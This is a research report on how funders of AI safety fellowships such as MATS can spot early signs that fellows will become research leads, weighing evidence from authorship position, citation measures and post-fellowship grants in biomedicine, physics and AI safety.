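# Early signs that a fellowship is producing AI safety research leads

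## Why leadership shows only after the funding decision

An AI safety research fellowship is a funded placement, usually a few months long, in which someone new to the field works on a research project under an experienced mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and fellowships have become the usual way for researchers to enter the field. The philanthropic funders who pay for these programs hope that some fellows will go on to lead research of their own. It normally takes years to find out whether they do, but funders have to decide about once a year whether to keep paying.

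### MATS as the example

MATS is a nonprofit program in Berkeley and London that began in late 2021 under the name ML Alignment Theory Scholars. Each cohort of fellows works full time for 10 to 12 weeks. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and has a research manager, who helps scope the project and get it moving again when it stalls. Mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

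Fellows produce a research plan partway through and a poster at the end. Those who want to continue can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS (2026) decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and poster. About three quarters of fellows go on to the extension, which makes up roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in the program. MATS provides each extension fellow with $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing, so six months cost about $94,000 per person. It commits this money after a single season's work.

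MATS has grown quickly. Its pilot was a six-week trial in which one researcher, Evan Hubinger, did all the mentoring, according to a contemporary account by SERI, the Stanford group that ran it. The first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*), the next had 58 fellows and 17 mentors (MATS, *Winter 2023*), and the largest so far had 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* gives a total of 631 researchers since late 2021. MATS is one program among many, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a literature review on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026 alone.

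Those people need someone to work for. The same review finds a strong supply of young researchers and too few senior ones to mentor them, and hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 described the same shortage. MATS's cohort sizes also suggest a need for mentors. The program had more than four fellows for every mentor in 2022 and has little more than one today. Some of that change comes from mentors sharing projects, but a program with today's ratio can't grow much without finding new mentors nearly as fast as new fellows.

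One good supervisor can help many fellows. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, nearly a tenth of everyone who has been through the program. Funders will also give very large sums to people who already lead. Coefficient Giving, a major AI safety funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its largest grant ever in the field is $160 million for a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

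### What counts as a research lead

In this report, a research lead is someone who chooses a research direction and is responsible for other people's work on it, without a supervisor directing them. This excludes excellent researchers who work alone and research managers who keep somebody else's projects on track. The field is short of research managers too, but theirs is a different job. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), research managers often don't need to be great researchers, and people with a background in project management or executive coaching can do the job well.

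Founding an organisation doesn't necessarily make a fellow a research lead either. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in the winter of 2022–23, now runs Apollo Research, a technical safety laboratory, and fits the definition. Another early fellow founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, which is leadership but not research leadership. Joseph Bloom didn't found a similar organisation, but he probably fits the definition because he heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. MATS has had a less demanding aim than producing research leads. SERI (2022) gave the program's main goal as helping scholars become strong, independent researchers over time. A research lead must be independent, but many independent researchers never supervise anyone.

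No field, including AI safety, keeps a register of research leads, so people who study scientific careers use markers that are easier to count. In biomedicine they usually use a researcher's first R01, the standard large research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding* (Michelson, 2022) followed 6,744 people who had won an NIH career development award, a grant for researchers on their way to independence, and recorded whether and when they got an R01 or a comparable grant. In physics, *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) counted someone as a principal investigator after three papers as last author, the position given by convention to the person who supervised the work. Other studies use a faculty post as the marker.

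None of these stand-ins matches leadership in a company or nonprofit laboratory. The head of a safety team at an AI company has no reason to apply for an R01, doesn't hold a faculty post, and may direct work that the company never publishes. Worse, studies that use these stand-ins can count such a person as a failure. Michelson had no way to identify award holders who had left the research workforce, so a scientist who left to run a group in industry would look the same as one whose career had stalled. She and colleagues counted only papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. A finding that some early sign predicts an R01 therefore applies to AI safety only to the extent that the two kinds of career are similar, which is mostly a matter of judgement.

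### Yearly decisions, five-year outcomes

A renewal decision is a funder's periodic choice to continue, change or end its support for a program. The dates in MATS's *Financial Transparency* suggest how often these decisions come. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $3 million in June 2024 and $382,029 that November. Together these equal the total in Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024), which ties the money to two cohorts. The same funder gave about $15 million more in July and September 2025. The first full-scale MATS cohort had started only two years before the 2024 award.

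Leadership takes longer than that. In Michelson's study, the biomedical researchers who won an R01 typically got it between five and six years after their early-career award. That figure understates the wait because it leaves out the researchers who had no R01 when the study ended, who were more than half of the group. By the time half of the eventual winners had their grant, only about 23% of all the award holders had one.

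The five-year benchmark comes from an old, slow-moving profession, and AI safety may well be quicker. Bloom was a fellow in the winter of 2023–24 and already heads a team. But the alumni a program features on its website are its fastest successes. The study of physicists excluded everyone who became a principal investigator within five years, to focus on typical careers, and the same rule would exclude most of the well-known MATS alumni. AI safety fellows may also take longer than five years, because NIH award holders have usually finished a doctorate, while 40% of the early MATS alumni who answered a survey had nothing above a bachelor's degree.

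The table follows one cohort from its first day. The last column assumes three cohorts a year, the pace MATS (2026) adopted with its first autumn program.

| Months since the start | What a funder can see | What is still out of sight | Later cohorts already begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Research plan, poster, the mentor's endorsement, who got an extension, perhaps a first paper | Whether a fellow can work without the mentor | 1 |
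| 12 | The results of a six-month extension, more papers, first jobs and grant applications | Who chooses the direction in those jobs | 3 |
| 24 | A publication record, grants won, who has stayed in the field, the first cases of supervising others, a few founders | Most of the eventual research leads, and whether new teams last | 6 |
| 60 | A first sizeable group of research leads, if AI safety moves at the pace of biomedicine | People who will lead later | 15 |

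The overlap is tighter than the table shows. The autumn 2026 MATS cohort finished on December 4, and the next begins on January 19, 2027. Offers for the next cohort were due in November, before the autumn fellows had presented any final work.

The first three rows are early indicators, which can be observed within about three years of a fellowship and might help forecast who becomes a research lead. Even these take time to appear, which makes cohorts hard to compare. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 33% to 40% of respondents from the newest cohort reported a publication, compared with 64% to 100% in the older groups. The groups had only 4 to 20 people each, and alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer. Even with a perfect survey, the gap would be little evidence that the newer fellows were weaker, because they had barely had time to publish.

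### Five terms for reading the evidence

Studies of early indicators report their results in a handful of statistical terms.

- The base rate is the share of a group that reaches the outcome, before anyone consults an indicator. In Michelson's study it was 46.7% for an R01, so a forecaster who knew nothing about an award holder should have put the chance at a little under one half.
- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reached the outcome scored higher on the indicator than a randomly chosen person who did not. If mentors' ratings had an AUC of 0.70, then in 70 out of 100 such pairs the future research lead would have the better rating, where a coin flip would manage 50.
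- Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same people agree, from -1 to 1. Two mentors who put ten fellows in exactly the same order have a rank correlation of 1, and if their orders have nothing to do with each other it will be near 0.
- A hazard ratio compares how fast two groups reach an outcome at any given time. Award holders at the 20 institutions with the most NIH career awards had a hazard ratio of 1.24 for an R01 against those outside the top 50, which means that among people still without the grant, those at the top institutions were getting it at a rate 24% higher.
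- Censoring is what happens when observation stops before the outcome has had its chance. Michelson stopped the clock at the end of 2020, so a researcher without an R01 on that date went into the analysis as "not yet" and not as "never".

Base rates deserve more attention than they usually get. An indicator that doubles someone's chance of leading raises it from 40% to 80% where leaders are common, but only from 5% to 10% where they are rare. In the second case, nine out of ten people with the indicator will still not lead. AUC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

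### How few long records there are

As of December 2026, only the handful of people in the MATS pilot started at least five years ago. A cutoff of about three years would also include the rest of the first four programs, which ran through summer 2023. MATS (2024) received survey responses from 72 alumni of those four programs and reported a response rate of 46%. That implies about 157 alumni, a quarter of everyone who has taken part in MATS.

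The program could count as a success even if very few of the 157 alumni became research leads, which makes it hard to test an indicator. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or research team. Founding is not the same as leading research, but using 10% as a rough guess at the base rate gives about 16 leads among the 157. If an indicator tested against all 157 careers had an AUC of 0.70, the standard approximation would give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55, which is barely useful, to 0.85, which is very good. With only the 72 who answered the survey, and about seven leads among them, the interval would run from 0.47 to 0.93, so the indicator might be no better than chance.

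The early cohorts also went through a different program. In summer 2022 the fellows spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, with a small group of mentors, when the field had far fewer places to work. The signs that predicted leadership for them may not predict it for a fellow in 2026. So most of the evidence on early indicators has to come from biomedicine, physics and other sciences with decades of records, and data from AI safety can only partly check whether it applies.

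### Two questions about any indicator

A funder might use an early indicator to predict which fellows will lead, or to judge whether the program works by checking if the indicator rises from one cohort to the next. An indicator that is useful for one purpose may not be useful for the other.

If fellows who publish in their first year became research leads twice as often as those who don't, that would be useful to know when choosing whom to support next. But if the program then made a workshop paper compulsory, every fellow would have one, and the number of future leads might not change, because publishing had been a sign of unusual ability or drive. An early measure used in place of the late outcome to judge whether a program had an effect is called a surrogate, and good surrogates are much harder to find than good predictors.

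Selection makes it even harder to tell whether the fellowship caused someone to become a research lead. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 cohort, and anyone accepted already had good prospects. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", and he is in a better position to know than most, but he had also done a PhD in machine learning before he arrived. Alumni records alone can't show how many fellows would have led research anyway, and a decision to renew the fellowship's funding depends on that number. For a decision about a single fellow, such as an extension or a first grant, a sign that predicts leadership can be enough, even if the fellowship didn't cause it.

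## Papers: first, middle and last authorship

Papers are usually the first public result of a fellowship, and a funder can count them without asking for anyone's opinion. In many laboratory sciences, the first author does most of the work, the last author supervises it, and the middle authors contribute. Research leads spend much of their time supervising, so a fellow's position on a paper may be a better sign of future leadership than the number of papers.

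### Author position and later grants

The best evidence on this comes from the 6,744 NIH career awards that Michelson studied, which began between 2000 and 2015. Michelson counted the papers linked to each award, by the holder's position on them, and checked who had won an independent research grant by the end of 2020. That could be an R01 or any grant from a longer list, which includes some much smaller ones. In all, 58.5% of the award holders won one. Half of the winners had theirs within 5.0 years, and for R01s alone the figure was 5.6 years. (The paper's abstract attaches the 5.6 years to the broader group of grants, but the results section shows that it belongs to R01s.)

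The table gives hazard ratios for winning any of these grants, relative to award holders with no papers in that authorship position. Michelson adjusted each ratio for the other two positions, the type of award, the citation rates of the journals, any move between institutions, and the number of awards the institution held.

| Papers linked to the award | As first author | As middle author | As last author |
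|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 1.99 |
| 5–9 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 2.72 |
| 10–24 | 1.78 | 0.99 | 3.17 |
| 25 or more | 2.40 | 0.94 | 3.12 |

Award holders with one to four last-author papers won grants at about twice the rate of those with none. First-author papers also helped, but it took ten or more to come close to the same ratio. Middle-author papers made no detectable difference at any number.

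In the raw data, 45% of award holders with no middle-author papers won a grant, compared with 80% of those with 25 or more. The relationship disappears after adjustment, probably because people who are middle authors on many papers are also first or last authors on many others. A funder who counts all of a fellow's papers would therefore give credit for some that don't improve the forecast.

In the study, 23% of the 687 award holders with no first- or last-author papers later won a grant, compared with 83% of the 1,554 with ten or more. But only a third of the award holders are in these two groups. Among the other 4,503, 55% won a grant, which is close to the overall rate, so for most people the combined number of first- and last-author papers barely changed the odds.

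Michelson's counts also imply rough AUCs of 0.70 for last-author papers, 0.64 for first-author papers and 0.62 for middle-author papers, each used alone. Even forecasts based on last-author papers, the best predictor of the three, would be wrong about many individuals.

### Timing, grant reviewers and people who left

Some of these papers may have come after the later grant, since Michelson required a link to the career award but gives no cutoff at the grant date. Nearly two thirds of the awards lasted five years, and a quarter of the eventual winners had their grant within three and a half, so many people probably won it while the award was still running. A new grant pays for students and postdocs, whose papers then list the grant holder last. To the extent that this happened, last authorship came after independence, and the ratios in the last column are too high to use as forecasts. This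 affects first-author papers less because researchers tend to write fewer of them once they have a group.

The grant reviewers also saw the applicants' publications, which NIH applicants list in a biographical sketch that reviewers consider when they score an application. Papers therefore help to win the grant, whatever they show about the applicant's ability. Michelson advises institutions that want more funding to encourage junior researchers to lead and supervise work. AI safety grantmakers and hiring managers read papers too, so part of this effect should also occur in AI safety. It should be weaker inside a company, where the people who choose a team's next head have already seen the candidates work.

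A third difficulty is that Michelson couldn't identify people who had left research. Michelson expected few of them, but the percentages count them as unfunded. Someone who left in the second year of an award would probably have few papers and no grant, so the 23% partly reflects who stayed in research. The percentages also combine award holders who started in 2000, and had two decades to publish and win a grant, with those who started in 2015 and had about five years.

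If first authors had an advantage only because they spent longer in research, middle authorship should look predictive too, since leaving early or starting late would reduce a person's papers of every kind. It does in the raw percentages, but the adjusted ratios for middle authorship are all close to 1. So the first-author advantage must have something to do with leading the work, or with the credit that reviewers give for it.

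### Can early papers predict later ones?

Much larger studies have tested whether a good early record leads to a good later one. A good later record is a less direct sign of leadership than a grant, but these studies can cover millions of people and the first few years of their careers, which is when a fellowship funder has to decide.

Early attempts used the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. In 2012 Acuna and colleagues published a formula for predicting a scientist's future h-index from their current h-index, the number of articles they had written, the years since their first article, the number of their articles in prestigious journals and the number of different journals they had published in. *A measure of success* (Jeang, 2012) reports that the formula was built on the records of 3,085 neuroscientists, 57 fruit fly researchers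 and 151 evolutionary biologists.

Penner, Pan and colleagues (2013) showed in *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* that the formula's apparent accuracy depended on pooling researchers of different ages. Its predictive power dropped significantly when they looked separately at people one, two or three years past their first paper. An h-index also never falls, so a scientist who has an h-index of 12 today will have at least 12 in five years. A formula can therefore seem accurate even if it can't predict how much the h-index will grow. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of forecasting research, accuracy fell sharply when researchers tried to predict that growth, and almost disappeared for people early in their careers.

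*Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact* (Mazloumian, 2012) also found that a scientist's past citations predict future citations of their existing papers well, but hardly predict citations of their later papers. *Prediction of junior faculty success in biomedical research* (von Bartheld, Houmanfar and Candido, 2015) compared junior faculty at the University of Nevada, Reno who went on to succeed with those who didn't. At the start, the average h-index was 12.0 for those who succeeded and 10.7 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

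The most thorough recent test is Ipeirotis and Tian's *Percentile in Percentile* (2021), which they revised in November 2026 with new data on 11.1 million authors. They avoid double counting by judging each person only on papers published after the forecast. They also propose their own score, PiP, meant to work before a researcher has had time to collect many citations.

PiP compares each paper with others from the same year, and each author with peers who published their first paper in the same year. For example, one author in the study, ten years into a career, had two papers in the most-cited 10% of their year. Of the author's peers, 63% had fewer than two such papers, so the author's standing at that threshold is 0.63. PiP is the average standing across every threshold from the median upwards, or 2∫₀.₅¹ g(θ)dθ, where g(θ) is the share of peers with fewer papers at or above percentile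 θ. This author's PiP is 0.37 because their standing is lower at most other thresholds.

To see how early the signs appear, Ipeirotis and Tian studied 306,854 authors who had at least three papers with three citations each by career age 3, meaning three years after their first paper. They defined future stars as the top tenth of this group by number of highly cited papers published at career ages 11 to 20, so a random pick would be a star 10% of the time. Of the top tenth by h-index at career age 3, 18% became stars, compared with 21% of the top tenth by PiP. With rankings taken at career age 5, the figures were 25% and 30%, and at career age 10 they were 42% and 49%.

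Three years into a career, a good citation measure doubles the odds of finding a future star, but about four out of five of the people chosen with it will not become one. Waiting longer improves accuracy more than switching to a better measure. Both PiP and the h-index become more than twice as accurate between career ages 3 and 10, while using PiP instead of the h-index saves less than two years, since PiP is as accurate at about career age 8 as the h-index is at 10.

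Simply counting articles predicts highly cited papers better than its reputation suggests. Among authors at career age 10, the count had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the number of highly cited papers in the next decade, compared with 0.43 for PiP and 0.35 for the h-index. But the count had no correlation with how well cited their later papers were on average, while PiP's correlation was 0.32. A high article count therefore shows little more than that a fellow will probably keep writing a lot.

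None of this measures whether anyone ran a research group. The study's closest test was whether the measures predicted senior honours, such as academy memberships, fellowships of learned societies and major prizes. Among all authors in the main analysis, PiP at career age 5 predicted a later honour with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the h-index and 0.69 for the article count. Every measure did much worse among people who were already notable, mostly university faculty, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.66 even at career age 10. AI safety fellows are also a selected group, since a program like MATS rejects most of its applicants, so the lower range is probably the better guide to how well paper counts work among them.

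Most fellows would not have a PiP score, because PiP requires three papers with at least three citations each, and 79% of authors with three papers at career age 3 don't meet that condition. A funder can still use the citation percentile of a single paper. Ipeirotis and Tian compared papers from the same year and found that a paper's citation rank after one year had a correlation of 0.72 with its rank after ten years. The correlation was 0.91 for its rank after three years. Ranks settle as quickly in computer science as in the average field. A funder can therefore know fairly soon whether a fellow's paper will be well cited, but can infer much less about the fellow's next one.

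Where the papers appear adds some information. In *Can the Journal Impact Factor Be Used as a Criterion*, Bornmann and Williams (2017) found that researchers who published in highly cited journals during their first five years wrote better-cited papers later, with effects they call low to medium. They included only people who were still publishing in 2012, so the result doesn't cover anyone who had stopped by then.

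*Identification of young talented individuals in the natural and life sciences* (Bornmann and Haunschild, 2022) compared researchers in the top 1% of their age group over their first ten years with those between the top 5% and the top 10%. When researchers were ranked by papers in leading journals, the typical member of the top group later had a median citation percentile of 68, against 59 for the comparison group. When they were ranked by papers as corresponding author, who answers for the work and often leads it, the figures were 55 and 52. This is nearly the reverse of what Michelson found, where leading and supervising papers mattered most. The results probably differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Publishing in good journals predicts citations, while taking responsibility for papers predicts winning a grant to run one's own project, which matters more for a research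 lead.

### Author order in machine learning

Machine learning has much the same convention as biomedicine, and most AI safety papers follow it, with the main contributor first and the senior researcher last. In a fellowship, the mentor is therefore normally the last author. A fellow will hardly ever be last author until they begin to supervise others, some time after the program. For the first year or so, then, a funder lacks the authorship position that predicted best in Michelson's data and has to rely on first-author papers. Those show that a fellow can carry out a project, but not who thought of it, which was often the mentor and is the more important question for a future research lead.

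Machine learning papers also commonly have two or more joint first authors, marked with asterisks and a note that they contributed equally. A program that identifies first authors by name order will count only the one listed first. EMBO, a European organisation for molecular biology, required applicants for its postdoctoral fellowships to have at least one first-author paper, and joint first authorship counted, according to the guidelines that Bornmann and Williams quote. A fellowship funder can also count joint first authors but should record how many people share the position, because being one of two equal authors is stronger evidence than being one of six.

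Some papers don't list authors by contribution. Technical reports from AI companies can have hundreds of authors, listed alphabetically or grouped by team. Theoretical computer scientists also list authors alphabetically, and Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, says this already made it hard to tell what each author had done. A fellow named Adams who works on the mathematical side of AI safety could be first author on many papers without leading any of them. For these papers, a funder has to read the contribution statement, if there is one, or ask the co-authors.

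### What MATS fellows have published

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), an analysis of MATS, has some data on papers by AI safety fellows. It is one of 31 related analyses on a website separate from the program's own, and its standing is uncertain. The site's overview page, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), lists no author and is marked "Generated 2026-05-10". It draws on application records, mentors' evaluations and survey answers that MATS doesn't publish, so it almost certainly comes from someone with access to the program's files. A remark about saving a data problem "to project memory" suggests that an AI agent did part of the work. A funder should ask MATS to confirm the figures before relying on them.

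The analysis matches applications to a tracker of alumni publications and groups fellows by the last stage they took part in. Its labels, such as 6.0 and 6.1, appear to separate fellows who stopped after the main program from those who continued into the funded extension. The figures below assume that reading.

| MATS program | Published, main program only | Published, with extension | Published, both groups together |
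|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 | 12 of 87 | None listed | 14% |

In cohort 6.0, 62% of fellows had a publication, compared with 14% in cohort 9.0, but the fellows in 6.0 had had about two years to publish and those in 9.0 only about six months. The last column shows the effect of time more clearly. The three oldest programs are between 65% and 77% with no downward trend, the next one, which had had about a year, is a little lower, and only the newest is far lower. Citations follow the same pattern, with a mean of 33 for fellows in 6.0 and 2 for those in 9.0. These numbers could still hide a real decline. To find it, a funder would need the date of each paper, so that it could compare what every cohort had published 12 months after it started.

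The difference between the two middle columns is harder to interpret. In program 6, 94% of the fellows with an extension had published, compared with 62% of the others. The extension gave them at least six more months of paid research time, but MATS had also chosen them based on their mentors' endorsements and their research plans. The extra time and the selection must both have contributed to the difference, but the table can't show how much each contributed.

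The analysis doesn't separate author positions, which is its biggest gap on the question of leadership. A fellow who was ninth of twelve authors counts as published, just like one who led the paper. If Michelson's result holds in AI safety, the tracker mixes papers that help to predict leadership with papers that don't. Recording each fellow's position and whether they shared it wouldn't take much work.

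The analyst also tried to predict who would publish from fellows' applications, using their education, the number of technical areas they knew, their score on the CodeSignal coding test and, for the two newest cohorts, reviewers' scores. The AUCs are 0.72 for cohort 6.0, 0.76 for 7.0, 0.78 for 8.0 and 0.75 for 9.0. These look better than anything in Michelson's study, but the analyst tested the model on the same people used to build it ("in-sample").

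This matters a lot with groups this small. Cohort 8.0 has 21 people, ten of whom had published. If the analyst had replaced each application with five random numbers, the model would still have found a combination that happened to fit, with an AUC of around 0.75 by a rough calculation. So the reported figures are about as high as a model with no real predictive power would get. The analyst warns that they are optimistic and would be lower for new people. The 95% interval for cohort 8.0 runs from 0.56 to 0.97, but it doesn't correct for overfitting because it describes the same overfitted model.

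Past publications may really predict later ones. In the two newest cohorts, the strongest single predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's previous publications, which fits the finding that productive people keep producing. But the page is inconsistent about how many people in cohort 9.0 have publications, with 12 in one table and 13 in another. Even a model that predicted papers perfectly would not show whether the people who write them become research leads.

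### When AI does much of the work

Every result so far comes from papers that people wrote mostly by themselves. In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say that AI tools now make it much easier to produce a paper on an important open problem in the field without understanding the problem. Someone who produces a paper this way might be unable to explain the result or decide what should come next, and a research lead has to make that decision.

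Submissions have grown very fast. According to the same document, ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, received 12,000 for its 2025 edition, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Submissions to two theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in a year. STOC had about 800 in each of the two previous years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665, despite new rules meant to limit them.

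If fellows in 2027 submit twice as many papers as fellows did in 2025, they are not necessarily better, because the whole field has sped up. Citation percentiles compare papers from the same year, but they can also mislead. If the field produced many more papers that nobody cites, every reasonably good paper would move into a higher percentile, even if its quality hadn't changed.

The meaning of each author position also changes. First authorship used to show that someone could do most of the work on a project. If an AI system ran the experiments and drafted the text, first authorship shows that the person could get the project finished, which is a different but useful skill. Last authorship used to mean supervising people. A fellow who directs a group of AI agents may be doing something similar, but is not yet responsible for another person's work. Having no papers may become a stronger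 warning sign, because papers are easier to produce than before. That wouldn't apply to fellows whose employers don't publish.

STOC responds by limiting submissions and testing the authors' understanding. Nobody may appear on more than five submissions, the authors' names are public, and they must disclose substantive use of AI. For each paper, an author must record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker must be visible, AI may not generate the presentation, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

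*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, points out that the five-paper limit could hurt students whose adviser is very active. If machine learning conferences adopted such a limit, it could also hurt a fellow whose mentor works with a dozen others, which matters to anyone counting papers. The post also raises the concern that the videos will put people who aren't native English speakers at a disadvantage.

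Disclosure rules help less than they might. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in papers for 2026 but will allow it for 2027 if authors disclose it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). That should tell readers more about how people produced a paper. But Fortnow expects authors to word their disclosures carefully, or even misleadingly, once evaluators start using them to judge people. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026) makes the general point that when evaluators can't observe quality and rely on a visible substitute, authors put more of their effort into the substitute.

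Hiring committees, like fellowship funders, have to judge people early, before the field has assessed their work. Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty advises committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also advises committees to test more thoroughly than before whether candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

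A funder could adapt this by asking each fellow to choose up to three papers, say what they personally decided in each, and answer questions about what they would do next. Watching half-hour recordings from a cohort of 120 would take about 60 hours. STOC does not require reviewers to watch every video, and a funder could also watch only some, such as those from fellows applying for an extension or a first grant. A random sample of fellows would be better for judging the program as a whole, because a program that picks its own examples will pick the best ones.

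## Grants won after the fellowship

Unlike a paper, a grant application describes what a fellow wants to do next. When a fellow wins a grant, people outside the program have judged that the plan is worth paying for and that the fellow can carry it out. Research leads in universities and nonprofits have to raise money throughout their careers, so an early grant looks like a good sign. But winning one also depends on the funder's taste, how much money is available that year and how much help the applicant gets.

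The K99/R00 award from the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) shows how much the money available and help with applications can affect who wins a grant. The award supports postdocs who want to set up their own laboratories, with up to two years of funding under a mentor and then up to three years of independent funding for those who find a faculty job. Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, report that 12.3% of applications succeeded in 2007 and 32.1% in 2016. Applicants are unlikely to have improved enough to explain that rise. Among institutions with at least 20 applications, success rates ranged from 5.7% to 50%. Some may train their postdocs better, and some may just be better at guiding them through the application.

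Reviewers' overall scores also correlated more strongly with ratings of the research plan (0.78) than with ratings of the candidate (0.65). An experienced mentor can improve a junior researcher's plan a lot in a few weeks, so a good score may partly reflect the mentor's work.

### What became of the K99/R00 applicants

Schmidt and colleagues checked what everyone who applied to NCI for the award between 2007 and 2017 had done by the end of 2022. Review panels discuss only about the top half of applications, so the rejected applicants fall into two groups, according to whether a panel ever discussed their proposal. The study also included holders of the F32, a fellowship that postdocs usually apply for two or three years earlier and that has no independent phase.

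| Group | Later applied for an independent NIH grant | Won an R01 or equivalent | Winners as a share of those who applied | Median years from PhD to first application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K99/R00 awardees | 89.8% | 65.6% | 73% | 8 |
| Rejected after discussion | 55.9% | 32.4% | 58% | 8 |
| Rejected without discussion | 47.7% | 18.6% | 39% | 9 |
| F32 holders | 38.1% | 20.7% | 54% | 8 |

The award is a good predictor, since awardees were twice as likely to win an R01 as the rejected applicants who came closest to getting it. Selection explains part of this difference. Among applicants who received no money from the award, 32.4% of those the reviewers discussed later won an R01, compared with 18.6% of those they didn't discuss. The reviewers had evidently picked up something about the applicants' prospects, although the applicants they discussed also tended to come from institutions with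 more cancer funding.

The award's effect is harder to determine. Awardees generally had better scores than the people who lost after discussion, so they would probably have done better anyway. But much of the gap arises because awardees applied for R01s more often. If those who lost after discussion had applied as often as awardees, and succeeded at the same rate as those in their group who did apply, about 52% would have won an R01, which would close more than half of the gap. Universities generally don't let postdocs apply for these grants, so applying mostly means having found a faculty job. The award may well have helped awardees find one. Of the 193 who answered a survey, 95% said it had, though they couldn't know how they would have done without it.

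NCI also wanted the award to help people become independent sooner, but there is no sign that it did. Awardees took a median of eight years from their PhD to their first application, the same as the discussed group. This comparison could hide a small benefit, because the median covers only people who applied. If the award kept some slower researchers in research long enough to apply, they would have raised the awardees' median.

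The F32 holders had all won a competitive fellowship, but they were less likely to apply for an independent grant than people whose K99/R00 proposals weren't good enough to discuss. Wanting to run a laboratory and trying to get the money for it may predict someone's future as well as winning a training fellowship does.

Lawson McLean, Kahr and Senft (2026), in *National Institutes of Health funding to neurosurgery departments, FY2015–FY2025*, found a similar contrast. Of the people whose first award was a mentored career grant, 40.4% later held an independent grant, compared with 8.0% of those who started with a fellowship. The real difference is probably smaller, because many of the fellowship holders were earlier in their careers and the study did not track anyone who moved to a different kind of department.

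Woitowich, Hengel and colleagues (2024) studied K99/R00 awards across the whole NIH in *Analysis of NIH K99/R00 awards and the career progression of awardees*. They first reported that about 89% of awardees reach the faculty phase, then found a counting error and corrected the yearly average to 81.8%. They cite earlier work in which about half of the awardees who reached the faculty phase later won an R01.

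The median wait for a major grant, counted from the start of the faculty phase, was 4.6 years for men who moved to one of the 25 institutions with the most NIH funding and 7.4 years for women who stayed at a less well-funded institution. All these people had won the same award and found a faculty job, so getting the next grant must depend on a good deal besides the ability that won them the award. Because the NIH doesn't publish data on rejected applicants, the study can't show how the winners would have done without the award.

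### Why one grant leads to another

A grant can help someone win the next one even if it doesn't improve their research. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) tested for it using a Dutch grant of up to €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. The Dutch research council ranks the applicants and funds everyone above a strict threshold. Applicants just above and just below the threshold are nearly equal, so later differences between them probably come from the grant.

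Of the narrow winners, 26% later won the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. One reason is that more of the winners applied for it (59% against 40%). The losers had stopped applying, though they were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad. Excluding the first grant, the winners had received about €180,000 more than the losers after eight years, which made their total over twice as large. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. Yet the grant made no visible difference to how much they published or how often they were cited.

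Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, report similar results from the UK's Medical Research Council. They compared 408 people who won an early-career award with 406 who reached the last stage and lost, weighting the groups to match on age, earlier funding, publications and other characteristics. The winners brought in more research money afterwards, but they found no overall difference in papers, citations or even last-author papers, the kind that best predicted later grants in Michelson's data. Women who won were cited more than women who lost. The study may have overestimated the funding gap, because it excluded 45 losers who had won a similar award elsewhere and were probably among the strongest.

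The Matthew effect isn't a problem for a funder who only wants to know which fellows will lead. Winning the Dutch grant helped people become professors, so it was a reason to expect that they would. The effect matters more when someone counts grants. If a fellow has three, the first made the other two more likely, so they aren't three independent endorsements.

### When rejection looks like an advantage

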